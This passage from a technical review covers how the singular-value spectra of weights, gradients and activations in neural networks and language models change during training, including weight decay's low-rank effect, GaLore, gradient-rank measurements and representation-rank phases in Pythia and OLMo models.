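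In a six-layer vision transformer, smaller initial weights led to changes of lower stable rank and made the stages easier to see, as the theory predicts. The pattern was still present at the default initialization scale. Training with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam produced similar increases in rank.

These experiments measure the change in the weights, and the rank of the change can rise while the effective rank of the weights falls. For example, a 100 by 100 weight matrix that starts as the identity has an effective rank of 100. If training first adds 10 to one singular value and later adds 10 to nine more, the rank of the change grows from 1 to 10, while the effective rank of the weights falls to 86.5 and then to 53.5. "Gradual rank increase" and "rank minimization" can therefore describe the same training run. Boix-Adserà and colleagues cite a finding that trained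 transformer weights are not low rank, and explain that the change can still be low rank because the initial weights need not be.

### Weight decay and the sum of singular values

Weight decay acts like a penalty on the sum of a matrix's squared singular values, which does not favour low rank in a single matrix. But when a network multiplies two matrices, applying decay to both affects their product differently.

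To stretch a direction by σ, the layers need factors a and b with ab = σ. Since a² + b² is never less than 2ab, the cheapest choice costs 2σ. The cost is therefore proportional to σ, not to its square. The same holds for whole matrices. If W = ABᵀ, and U and V are matrices whose columns are W's output and input directions, then

Σσ = Tr(UᵀABᵀV) ≤ ‖A‖ ‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm of A. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The summed squared norms of the factors are thus at least twice the nuclear norm of their product, and they equal it when the factors share each singular value evenly.

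Weight decay on a single matrix penalizes one singular value of 4 and four singular values of 2 equally, because the squares sum to 16 in both cases. If each matrix is instead the product of two balanced factors and decay applies to the factors, the penalty is 8 for the first matrix and 16 for the second.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, worked out the consequences for a two-layer linear network. If the penalty is λ/2 times the summed squared norms of the factors, the growth equation becomes

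dσ/dt = 2σ(s − λ − σ)

A direction with a target s above λ settles at s − λ, and one with a target below λ shrinks to zero. For targets of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and λ = 1.5, the final singular values are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the effective rank is 2.55. The same penalty on a single matrix would divide every target by 1 + λ, giving 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The effective rank would stay at 3.60.

Kobayashi and colleagues also proved that, for any differentiable loss, every local minimum of the loss with decay on the factors corresponds to a local minimum of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty on the product, within the rank that the factors allow. The effect can appear before training converges, because under gradient descent with very small steps any imbalance between the factors shrinks exponentially. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1, the imbalance halves in about 350 steps. They derived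 similar results for momentum and for the form of weight decay commonly used with Adam.

With more than two layers, the pressure towards low rank becomes stronger. For L layers with a given product, the smallest possible sum of squared norms is L Σσ^(2/L). Balzano and colleagues print half this sum with the constant 2/L, but the constant should be L/2. For example, when L = 3, the squares of three numbers whose product is 1 add up to at least 3, and half of that is 3/2, not 2/3. The error changes the strength of the penalty but not its form. The table compares the penalties for the two products from the earlier example.

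| Layers | One singular value of 4 | Four singular values of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 22.6 |

The two-layer result applies directly to attention, because a transformer multiplies its query and key matrices, and its value and output matrices, with no nonlinear function between them. It does not apply directly to the two matrices of an MLP block, because they have a nonlinear function between them.

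In experiments, Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay significantly reduced the rank of both attention products, even when the network never saw the same data twice. They also saw signs of the effect in the published weights of the language model LLaMA 2, whose developers used the common decay strength of 0.1. The lower rank could damage language modelling, and setting the decay for attention layers separately from the rest had advantages. The damage may occur because, as the threshold in the linear model suggests, decay removes any direction that reduces the loss too little, whether it fits noise or a rare but genuine pattern.

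### Measurements in four kinds of network

Yunis and colleagues tested whether the linear theory's predictions about spectra hold in real networks, which have nonlinear functions, unbalanced starting weights and layers of many shapes. They trained the four networks in the table, mostly with settings from earlier work, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Network | Task | Optimizer | Decay strengths compared |
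|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Classifying CIFAR-10 images | SGD | 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 |
| UNet | Generating handwritten digits | AdamW | 0, 0.1, 1, 10 |
| LSTM | Transcribing speech | AdamW | 0, 0.1, 1, 10 |
| 12-layer transformer | Predicting Wikipedia text | AdamW | 0, 0.1, 1, 10 |

AdamW is Adam with weight decay applied as a separate step. VGG and UNet are convolutional networks, and an LSTM processes a sequence one element at a time.

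In all four networks, the largest singular values grew disproportionately fast, and the effective rank of nearly every matrix fell during training. The size of the fall varied between layers, though Yunis and colleagues' normalization makes the falls hard to compare. The normalization does not affect the downward trend within each layer. In VGG, the curves also changed abruptly midway through training, probably because the schedule cut the learning rate tenfold.

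Raising the weight decay lowered the rank in every network, until the weights collapsed towards zero. VGG's weights collapsed at a smaller nominal weight decay than those of the other networks. Yunis and colleagues suggest that the choice of optimizer may explain this, and the learning rates are consistent with that explanation. At the initial learning rates, a weight decay of 0.1 removes about 1% of each weight per step in VGG, while a weight decay of 10 removes 0.6% in the transformer.

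Moderate weight decay could also improve performance on held-out data. Yunis finds that, very roughly, lower rank tends to accompany better generalization and a smaller gap between training and validation loss, until the rank falls so far that performance collapses. The sweep changes the size of the weights along with their rank, so it can't show that lower rank caused the improvement. Yunis also expects the lowest workable rank to depend on the task, since a language model may have to memorize rare words while a ten-class image classifier does not.

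Yunis and colleagues tested which part of the spectrum matters by removing half of the singular values from every matrix except the last layer's, at each stage of training, without retraining. Keeping only the top half gave almost the same performance as the full network, while keeping only the bottom half gave a worse approximation. More weight decay narrowed the gap between the full network and the one with only the top half.

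This truncation shows that large singular values matter more than small ones to what these networks compute, but it is a weak test of low rank because it keeps half of the directions. Even in a large square random matrix, which contains nothing learned, the top half of the singular values accounts for about 89% of the sum of squares, so keeping that half would preserve most of the matrix.

Comparing networks trained on true and random labels controls better for the effects of training itself. Yunis and colleagues trained a four-layer MLP on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes through the data, once with the true labels and once with random ones, at the same constant learning rate. Both networks fitted their training labels perfectly, but the middle layers had a much lower rank with the true labels. Yunis later found a similar but smaller difference in VGG. An LSTM also showed a similar difference, although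 it could not memorize all the random labels.

The linear model suggests an explanation, because its final singular values match those of the relation between inputs and labels. Examples in a true class share structure, which produces a few strong directions, whereas random labels spread the relation over many weak ones. On this account, the rank of the weights reflects how concentrated the training signal is. This concentration often differs between learnable and unlearnable labels, but a real rule could also require many directions.

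Consecutive layers in these networks do not align as the linear theory predicts. If they did, each leading output direction of one layer would match the corresponding input direction of the next, and the absolute value of their inner product would be 1. For two random directions in 768 dimensions, the transformer's width, it would average about 0.03. Yunis and colleagues found no alignment at the start of training. Weak alignment then appeared among the top directions and later became more diffuse. Alignment was clearer between the transformer's query and key matrices, which have no nonlinear function between them.

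At the highest weight decay, the transformer's layers did align closely, even across nonlinear functions, but the other networks' layers did not. The middle layers of the four-layer MLP stayed aligned when it was trained on true labels, but when it was trained on random labels they aligned at first and then lost the alignment. Yunis also found slightly more alignment in an MLP with smaller starting weights, and more with larger learning rates. These results partly fit the theory, but the rank also fell in many networks where the theory's main assumption did not hold. The 2024 paper therefore concludes that the mechanism may differ from the one in linear networks. Its measurements left out the residual connections, which carry signals around a layer, so they could have missed some of the alignment between distant layers.

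Yunis and colleagues also found that the top singular vectors settled into their final directions earlier than the others. When they split a training run into two after the top vectors had begun to settle, the resulting networks shared their top directions, and averaging their weights gave a network that still worked. Networks trained from different initializations did not share top directions, and averaging their weights did not give a working network, even when they processed the data in the same order. The top directions therefore depend on the starting weights as well as the task, so two networks can have similar spectra but different top directions.

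### Language models of different sizes

The small transformer in these experiments was configured much like the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Diehl Martinez and colleagues measured the Pythia models themselves, at five sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked the matrices that project the outputs of attention and MLP blocks into the residual stream. The checkpoints ran from initialization to step 143,000, closely spaced over the first 1,000 steps and mostly 10,000 steps apart later.

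The weight rank settled early in training in the larger models but kept falling until the end in the smaller ones, mainly in their later layers. The larger models also used a slightly greater fraction of their available directions.

The falling rank in the small models does not seem to be a sign of successful learning, because small language models tend to get worse late in pretraining. Diehl Martinez and colleagues did the study to explain this decline. They compared each layer's activations at every checkpoint with its final activations, using a similarity score that reaches 1 when the two match up to rotation and scale. After 20% of training, the score in the 2.8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.8 for MLP layers and 0.7 for attention layers, while in the two smallest models it was about 0.5. Within a model, layers with higher weight rank tended to converge earlier.

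For attention layers, the correlation between high weight rank and early convergence was 1.00 in the two smallest models and 0.73 in the largest. For MLP layers, it fell from 0.63 to 0.11. The perfect correlations come from only six layers in the 70-million-parameter model and twelve in the 160-million-parameter model. All the figures also depend on the thresholds chosen to convert each property into a yes or no. Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe the relationship as purely correlational.

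The Pythia models differed in learning rate as well as size. The peak rate was 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.00016 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. For the same decay strength, weight decay therefore shrank the smallest model's weights about six times faster, which could explain part of the continuing fall in its rank even if the models did not differ in what they learned.

Yunis examined the seventh-layer MLP in four Pythia models, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The singular values again grew unequally, but they shrank as training went on. A smaller proportion became large in the 2.8-billion model than in the 410-million one. This is compatible with the higher effective rank that Diehl Martinez and colleagues reported for larger models, because effective rank also counts the many moderate singular values beneath the few large ones. Yunis stopped at 2.8 billion parameters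 because computing the decompositions took too much memory.

More recently, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied weight decay directly in Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, stronger decay lowered the rank of the attention matrices, while the default strength of 0.1 left their rank nearly full. Common training settings can therefore produce a working language model whose attention matrices show little sign of low rank. This result does not necessarily conflict with the evidence of rank reduction in LLaMA 2, which used the same decay strength, because the total effect of decay also depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

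The models with stronger decay learned new tasks better. When Han and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on 140 tokens (words or word pieces) per parameter, a decay strength of 0.1 gave a lower validation loss than 0.3 or 1.0. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, however, the model trained with 0.3 performed best. Stronger decay also reduced overfitting and made different classes of input easier to separate with a linear classifier, so the experiment does not isolate the contribution of lower rank.

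## What the spectrum of a gradient shows

A gradient's spectrum depends on the examples in the batch as well as on the network, so its effective rank is harder to interpret than that of the weights. Still, compression might appear in the gradients before it appears in the weights, because every change in a weight matrix, apart from weight decay, comes from a gradient.

### A sum over tokens

For each token, let z = Wx be the layer's result before the nonlinear function. Working backwards from the loss, the training program finds the token's error signal δ, a vector whose entries are the rates at which the loss would change with each entry of z. A small change in the weight in row j and column k changes z_j by x_k times as much, and therefore changes the loss by δ_j x_k times as much. So the gradient from one token is the outer product δxᵀ, the matrix with δ_j x_k in row j and column k. Every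 row is a multiple of x, so the rank of this matrix is one. For a batch of n tokens, the gradient is the sum

G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + … + δₙxₙᵀ = DXᵀ

where the columns of D are the error signals and the columns of X are the inputs. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, and each factor has n columns. The rank of G is therefore at most n, at most the rank of the inputs and at most the rank of the errors.

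*Backward Lens* (2024) states as a lemma that a gradient matrix's rank is at most the number of tokens, and notes that the rank is lower still when inputs or errors are linearly dependent. *DAGER* (2024) is a method for recovering a language model's input text from its gradients. It relies on the gradients of the query, key and value matrices being less than full rank when the batch has fewer tokens than the layer's width.

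With large batches, the errors may limit the gradient's rank instead. In a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the output errors sum to zero over the classes, so with ten classes the last layer's gradient has rank at most nine. This limit is much looser for language models, which choose between tens of thousands of tokens. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) measured the matrix of output errors in Pythia models. Its rank grew rapidly with batch size and approached the size of the vocabulary. Reconstructing 99.9% of it took up to 30,000 components, although a relatively small number captured 50 to 70%. These errors reach the hidden layers through an output matrix whose rank is at most the model's width. In the five model families that Godey and Artzi tested, this step removed 95 to 99% of the error matrix's norm.

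Batch size can change the gradient's effective rank even when the network stays the same. Suppose each token's input is the sum of two unit vectors, one shared by all tokens and one unique to that token, and its error signal has the same form. Suppose also that the unit vectors making up the inputs are all perpendicular to each other, as are those making up the error signals. The average gradient over n tokens then has one singular value of 1 + 1/n and n − 1 singular values of 1/n.

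| Tokens in the batch | Largest singular value | Each of the others | Effective rank | Squared nuclear-to-Frobenius ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 5.35 | 3.08 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 19.4 | 3.88 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 0.001 | 63.0 | 3.99 | 1.00 |

The effective rank grows roughly as 2√n with the number of tokens n in the batch, because the tokens' private contributions become smaller but more numerous and always make up about half of the sum. The stable rank hardly changes. Comparing gradient rank across checkpoints therefore requires the same batch size each time, and preferably the same batch.

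### Four spectra with one name

Researchers use "gradient spectrum" for at least four different matrices.

| Matrix | What one row holds | Rank cannot exceed | What shapes it besides the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of one batch | The slopes for one of the layer's outputs | The limits derived above | Batch size |
| Stack of per-sample gradients | The whole gradient from one example, flattened | The number of examples | Differences in size between examples |
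| Optimizer's update | The step for one of the layer's outputs | The layer's smaller dimension | Momentum, rescaling, weight decay |
| Stack of updates over time | The whole update from one step, flattened | The number of steps | The optimizer and the length of the window |

An update can have a quite different spectrum from the gradient that produced it. For example, a gradient with rows (10, 1) and (1, −1) has singular values of 10.09 and 1.09 and an effective rank of 1.38. On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own absolute value, which leaves a multiple of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). That matrix has equal singular values, so the update has an effective rank of 2. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) reports a similar difference in a transformer with 124 million parameters, where the raw gradients had heavy-tailed spectra and AdamW's updates had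 more uniform ones. Muon, a newer optimizer, is designed to make the singular values of each update nearly equal, so its updates have a high effective rank whatever the network is learning.

A stack of per-example gradients shows differences between examples that the average gradient can hide. In *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, Xu (2026) stacked 512 per-example gradients from a small transformer learning modular addition and subtracted the mean. The leading direction of the centered stack had a cosine of only 0.05 to 0.35 with the average gradient at the three checkpoints tested.

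### The argument for low-rank gradients

The best-known argument that gradients are low-rank comes from an attempt to save memory. Adam stores two running averages for every weight, which take twice as much memory as the weights. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GaLore*, reduced this memory use by projecting each gradient onto its leading singular directions, running Adam in that smaller space and recomputing the directions every few hundred steps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, and it performed comparably to one trained normally. The weights could still reach full rank because the directions changed during training.

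Their theoretical argument starts from a class of networks that includes linear and deep ReLU networks. For these, they show that the negative gradient of a layer is a sum of terms of the form A − BWC, where B and C have no negative eigenvalues. If there is one such term and its matrices stay constant, a step of size η changes the negative gradient G to

G − ηBGC

Each component of G along the eigenvectors of B and C is multiplied by 1 − ηbc at each step, where b and c are the corresponding eigenvalues. Components with a large bc vanish quickly, so the slowest ones eventually make up nearly all of the remaining gradient. For example, if two components start out equal and lose 10% and 20% per step, the second is less than a tenth of the first after 20 steps. The gradient becomes low rank because the network has corrected the errors that it can correct quickly. This is a sign of progress towards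 convergence, but the same would happen if the network were memorizing.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a general gradient need not have low rank. Their argument also assumes plain gradient descent and coefficients that stay constant, which they expect to hold only approximately and for some time. Even under these assumptions, their general bound on the stable rank late in training is n/2, where n is the layer's input dimension. That is about twice the stable rank of a square random matrix, so a gradient could satisfy the bound without any learned structure.

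The derivation of that bound also has a gap. The bound divides by the part of the gradient that lies in input directions no example reaches. The gradient is a sum of outer products with the inputs, so under the stated assumptions this part is exactly zero. Zhao and colleagues describe a zero here as a rare failure. The decay argument still holds, because the slowest-decaying non-zero components still dominate, but it does not establish the figure of n/2.

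In *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) derived a much stronger result for a narrower case, the first layer of a two-layer network with a single output. Each example's error signal at the hidden layer is the vector of second-layer weights, scaled by the output error and multiplied entry by entry by the slope of the nonlinear function. If that slope were the same for every example, all the error signals would be multiples of one vector and the gradient would have rank one.

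The slopes do vary, and Sonthalia and colleagues worked out how this affects the gradient when the inputs are Gaussian and one direction varies much more than the rest. The gradient is then close to the sum of two rank-one matrices. One depends on how the ordinary part of the inputs correlates with the remaining errors, and the other points along the strong input direction. With n examples, let the extra standard deviation in the strong direction be n^ν. Under further conditions, the gradient is roughly rank one when ν is below 1/4 and rank two when ν is between 1/4 and 1/2. Above 1/2 it can return to rank one, now aligned with the strong input direction. Their experiments used n = 750, which puts the two thresholds at extra standard deviations of about 5 and 27. The error-related matrix is weaker relative to the other with ReLU than with smooth activation functions.

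In this model, a gradient can be low rank because one direction dominates the inputs, even if that direction is unrelated to the labels. The proofs assume fewer examples than input dimensions. The model also has only one output, which removes most of the variety in the errors, so the result does not carry over directly to a language model.

### Diffuse gradients from concentrated activations

Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, found gradients that were far from low rank. They asked when an update with equal singular values, as in Muon, should reduce the loss more than an ordinary gradient step. They derived the condition that, for each layer, what they call the gradient's nuclear rank (the squared ratio of its nuclear norm to its Frobenius norm) should be at least as large as the stable rank of the layer's input activations.

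They checked the condition while training a small language model with code from the NanoGPT project. The activations inside the transformer blocks had a low stable rank throughout training, far below the maximum of 3,072 for the MLP activations. The gradients for the MLP weights and for most of the attention weights had large nuclear ranks for the whole run. The nuclear rank of the token embedding gradient rose from roughly 100 to 400, and that of the output layer gradient averaged about 43 over the last 1,000 steps.

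This does not break the limits derived above, which concern exact rank. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they have a large mean x̄, and this one direction dominates the activation matrix. The gradient can be split accordingly:

G = (Σδ)x̄ᵀ + Σδ(x − x̄)ᵀ

If the errors sum to nearly zero over the batch, the first term nearly disappears even when the mean is large. The rest of the gradient comes from deviations from the mean, which can point in many directions. A concentrated activation spectrum is therefore poor evidence that the gradients are concentrated, even within a single layer.

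The pattern depends on the nonlinear function. In a simplified regression model, Davis and Drusvyatskiy replaced ReLU with a gated function, which multiplies two projections of the input and whose outputs have a much smaller mean. The activations' stable rank then grew with the width of the layer, while the gradient's nuclear rank stayed modest. The condition failed, and ordinary gradient descent reached a much lower loss than the equal-singular-value method.

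### A few large directions and a long tail

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of measure, since Zhao and colleagues bound the stable rank and Davis and Drusvyatskiy use a ratio that gives small singular values more weight. In *No Subspace to Track*, Thomas (2026) measured both ends of the spectrum in Pythia models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters. Between a few and about 20 directions held half of the gradient's summed squared singular values, yet the entropy rank on squared values ranged from 89 to 358. The top 128 directions kept 67 to 73% of the squared total as the larger model trained, but only 46 to 68% of the sum of the unsquared values across the two models.

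Balzano and colleagues summarize earlier work as showing that gradients lie approximately in a slowly changing low-rank subspace. Thomas tested this by splitting a batch in half at a single step and computing the top 128 directions from each half. On a scale where 1 means the sets share nothing, the two sets differed by 0.725, while sets computed a full GaLore refresh apart differed by 0.742. Most of the subspace's apparent movement over time was therefore sampling variation already present within one step. Only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible between the two halves. In ten language models of up to 8 billion parameters, the disagreement ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. Among the Pythia models, the number of reproducible directions fell from about 50 at 70 million parameters to about 21 at 6.9 billion.

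On this account, GaLore does not need a stable subspace. Apart from the few large directions, many different sets of 128 directions capture a similar share of the gradient, so the method can replace most of its directions at each refresh and still reduce the loss. GaLore's success is therefore weak evidence for its original premise.

The long tail contains some signal as well as noise. Averaging N independent gradients would shrink pure noise in proportion to N^(−1/2), but Thomas found that the tail shrank roughly as N^(−1/4). *Spectra* (2026) reports that in a Qwen3 model with 600 million parameters, the smaller singular directions of an averaged gradient varied more from sample to sample, relative to their size. This is consistent with the tail containing patterns that only a few examples use, so a measure that ignores the tail may miss the learning of rare patterns.

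The largest singular values can be misleading too, because they may come from noise. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* separated each batch gradient in the 124-million-parameter model into signal and noise. The noise often had singular values larger than the norm of the signal, in directions nearly perpendicular to the signal's main ones. One such singular value would lower the stable rank of the batch gradient even if the signal had not changed.

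### Gradient rank during training

Diehl Martinez and colleagues tracked the gradients of the Pythia models as well as their weights, computing the gradients on the last batch of the training set at every checkpoint. The effective rank of the gradients, as a fraction of the available dimensions, declined gradually. It was generally higher in the larger models and less stable in the later layers of the smaller ones.

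The attention layers of the 2.8-billion-parameter model were an exception, with a lower average gradient rank than in smaller models. Diehl Martinez and colleagues explain that these layers had settled early and that settled layers have lower gradient rank than layers still converging. But within a model they found the opposite pattern, in which layers with a high gradient rank tended to converge early. For attention layers, the correlation between gradient rank and early convergence was between 0.85 and 1.00 in the four smaller models and 0.52 in the largest. For MLP layers, it fell from 1.00 in the smallest model to 0.18 in the largest.

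The decline is clearer in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a model writes several answers to a problem and an automatic checker rewards the correct ones. Chen, Zhao and Wen (2026), in *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. After a brief initial fluctuation, the number of directions needed to capture a fixed share of the gradient's squared size fell steadily. Under supervised fine-tuning, which trains on given answers, the gradient's spectrum broadened slightly instead. Replacing the reward with a random one removed most of the concentration.

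The random-reward control shows that training on the model's own answers does not fully explain the effect, but it does not show that the model found a simpler way to reason. The algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. If the answers are all right or all wrong, that problem contributes nothing to the main part of the gradient. As the model learns to solve more problems, fewer of them may contribute to it. Random rewards would still differ among the answers to most problems, so this explanation also fits the control.

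*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) seems to report the opposite contrast between the two kinds of training. At the start of training on school mathematics problems, the effective gradient rank of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was 2.3 for supervised fine-tuning and 24.4 for GRPO. The two findings are compatible because this one concerns the starting level and the other concerns the trend. The level also depends on the model. In the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter version, it was 12.6 for fine-tuning and 5.9 for GRPO. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the fine-tuning gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.87, so their low rank probably reflects one large correction shared by most examples.

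Concentrated gradients can also accompany failure. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three speech-recognition models on five Chinese dialects at three learning rates. At each step they stacked one gradient per dialect and computed the stack's participation ratio, which lies between 1 and 5. In successful runs the ratio rose quickly and stayed near 5. In failed runs, which included every model at the highest learning rate, the ratio either stayed low for long periods or kept fluctuating widely.

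A value near 5 means that the five gradients are almost perpendicular and similar in size, as one would expect once a model has corrected the errors that the dialects share. A low value can arise either because the gradients point in the same direction or because one is much larger than the others. For example, five perpendicular gradients with lengths 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a participation ratio of only 2.0. The measure also doesn't capture the rank of any layer's gradient, so it can rise while Chen and colleagues' curves fall without contradiction.

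### Does descent stay in a tiny subspace?

An older claim about gradients concerns the loss surface rather than a single layer. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found that after a short period of training the gradient lies mostly within the few most sharply curved directions, about as many as there are classes in the data. They suggested that learning may take place in this small, slowly changing subspace. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023) later proved a similar alignment for some simple classification problems.

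A gradient can align with a steep direction even when all of the learning happens in another. For example, if the loss is ½(100a² + b²), with a = 0.3 and b = 10, the gradient is (30, 10). The steep direction a then holds 90% of the gradient's squared length, but b accounts for 92% of the loss. With a step size of 0.02, a alternates between 0.3 and −0.3, while b shrinks by 2% per step. After 100 steps, b has fallen to about 1.3, which accounts for all of the reduction in loss, and a's share of the gradient's squared length has risen to 99.8%.

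In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2025), Song and colleagues tested the claim in real networks. When they kept only the part of each update inside the top Hessian subspace, the loss stopped falling. When they removed that part instead, training worked about as well as before. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) therefore selects Hessian directions by their share of the gradient instead of by their curvature. Neither way of selecting directions measures the effective rank of a layer's gradient, because these studies treat the gradient as one long vector, which has no spectrum of its own.

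### The spectral edge

Stacking such vectors over time produces a matrix that does have a spectrum. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) stacked the parameter updates from a short window of training steps, typically 10 to 30, and looked for the largest ratio between neighboring singular values. Xu calls the gap between those two values the spectral edge and proposes that sudden changes in learning occur when it opens or closes. Changes in the gap preceded grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay and in 1 of 24 without it.

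This comparison does not isolate the gap's role, because weight decay contributes directly to every update and so can alter the spectrum by itself. Weight decay also strongly affects whether these networks grok. The gap's position also depends on the optimizer. In a language model with 51 million parameters, the gap came after the first singular value with Muon and after the second with AdamW. The gap can also be small. In GPT-2, the largest ratio was only about 1.12, although the theory assumes a ratio far above 1.

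In the later paper on gradient directions, Xu compared stacks of updates with stacks of gradients in networks learning modular arithmetic. Xu measured how strongly a small change to the attention weights affected the network's internal features, relative to a change in a random direction. The leading update directions had peak effects about 3 to 9 times as large as random ones, while the leading gradient directions had effects more than 100 times as large. Xu points out that the gradient result is nearly guaranteed, because the gradient and the feature measure are built from the same derivatives. A network learning four operations at once gave more informative results. Its update directions had no more effect than random ones, but gradients computed separately for each operation gave directions 20 to 45 times as effective.

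Xu also tested whether the leading directions were necessary for grokking. Removing three of them from each AdamW update seemed to make networks learning addition grok 1.21 times as fast. But AdamW's running averages still contained information from the full gradient. When Xu removed the directions from the gradient before AdamW processed it, grokking took 3,300 steps on average, compared with 3,358 in the control, and Xu withdrew the claim of a speed-up as an artefact.

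A different speed-up remained when Xu kept only three directions of the attention update. Networks grokked about twice as fast, and three random directions worked as well as the leading ones. Xu concludes that most of the ordinary attention update is redundant, but a simpler possibility is that this task needs little training of attention. The attention weights form a vector of 131,072 numbers, so three random directions capture about 0.5% of the length of a typical update, and keeping only those directions nearly freezes the weights. In the version that projected the gradient first, AdamW then rescaled the result entry by entry, so the final update was no longer confined to three directions. Neither version cleanly tests whether low-rank learning is faster.

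### What a fall in gradient rank can mean

A fall in the gradient's effective rank may mean that fewer kinds of error remain, which is the interpretation closest to compression. If so, the fall should persist with a different or larger batch, and the loss should have dropped on the examples whose errors disappeared. The network may still have memorized those examples, so the loss on similar held-out examples matters more than the effective-rank curve.

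A few examples with very large gradients can cause the same fall. If 1,000 tokens have perpendicular gradients of equal size, the effective rank and stable rank are both 1,000. If one token's error then becomes 100 times as large, the effective rank drops to 723 and the stable rank to 1.1. Removing the examples with the largest gradients and measuring again would show whether they caused the fall.

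Convergence can raise or lower the gradient's effective rank. The rank may fall as the slowest errors to shrink come to dominate the gradient, as Zhao and colleagues argue. But it can also rise, because differences between examples make up more of each batch gradient as the average gradient shrinks. The gradient's size and its agreement between two halves of a batch help distinguish the cases. Instability is easier to recognize if the loss rises or the rank keeps fluctuating, though Wang and colleagues found that the loss can change only moderately while recognition collapses.

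None of these explanations requires the weight matrix to lose rank. A hundred successive rank-one gradients, if mutually perpendicular, can add up to a change of rank 100.

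## Representation rank in language models: collapse, growth and contraction

The number of dimensions a layer's activations fill depends on its inputs as well as its weights, so it can't be determined from weights or gradients alone. If a linear layer has weight matrix W and its inputs have covariance C, its outputs have covariance WCWᵀ, so a low rank in either W or C limits the exact rank of the outputs.

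The link between effective ranks is looser. Suppose a layer's inputs have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1.

| Layer | Stretch factors of W | Weight rank | Output variances | Representation rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its input | 1 and 1 | 2.00 | 100 and 1 | 1.06 |
| Shrinks the first coordinate tenfold | 0.1 and 1 | 1.36 | 1 and 1 | 2.00 |
| The same, with a residual connection | 0.1 and 1 | 1.36 | 121 and 4 | 1.15 |

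The layer in the second row has more concentrated weights than the layer in the first, but more diffuse activations. A residual connection adds the layer's input back to its output, which here mostly restores the imbalance. With this connection, a rank-one W no longer limits the output to one dimension. Nonlinear functions further weaken the relationship between the spectra of the weights and activations. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) has equal singular values, but if every input has positive entries, ReLU sets the second output to zero and the activations lie on a line.

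### Three phases in pretraining

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the representation rank of two families of language models across their public checkpoints. They ran 15,000 sequences of web text, each up to 512 tokens long, through every checkpoint and kept the last layer's activation vector at the last token of each sequence. The model predicts the next token from this vector, which can include information from all the earlier tokens in the sequence.

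They computed two measures from the covariance matrix of these vectors. The first is RankMe, which equals the representation rank here because their formula uses the matrix's eigenvalues instead of unsquared singular values. The second is a decay exponent α, fitted on the assumption that the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α). A larger α means a more concentrated spectrum, unlike the tail exponent of a weight matrix, which is smaller when the spectrum is more concentrated.

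If the spectrum follows an exact power law in 2,048 dimensions, decay exponents of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 correspond to representation ranks of about 1,590, 281 and 20. With 4,096 dimensions, an exponent of 1 corresponds to a rank of about 431. The same exponent gives a higher rank in a wider model, so the exponent is easier to compare across widths, as long as the spectrum follows a power law.

Li and colleagues studied Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. The models' loss fell almost steadily during training, but their representation rank collapsed, grew two- to threefold, and then contracted. Li and colleagues call these phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". Early in training, the models wrote very poor text. After 1,000 steps, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model still repeated the same few words.

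The order of the phases did not depend on the number or length of the sequences, or on which text the researchers used. Intermediate layers went through the same phases as the last one.

### Short phrases, science questions and trivia

To find out what the models were learning in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of an ∞-gram model, which predicts the next token from counts of what followed the longest matching phrase in the training data. On TriviaQA questions, 89% of the matching phrases had five tokens or fewer, so the comparison mostly measures how closely a language model reproduces the statistics of short phrases.

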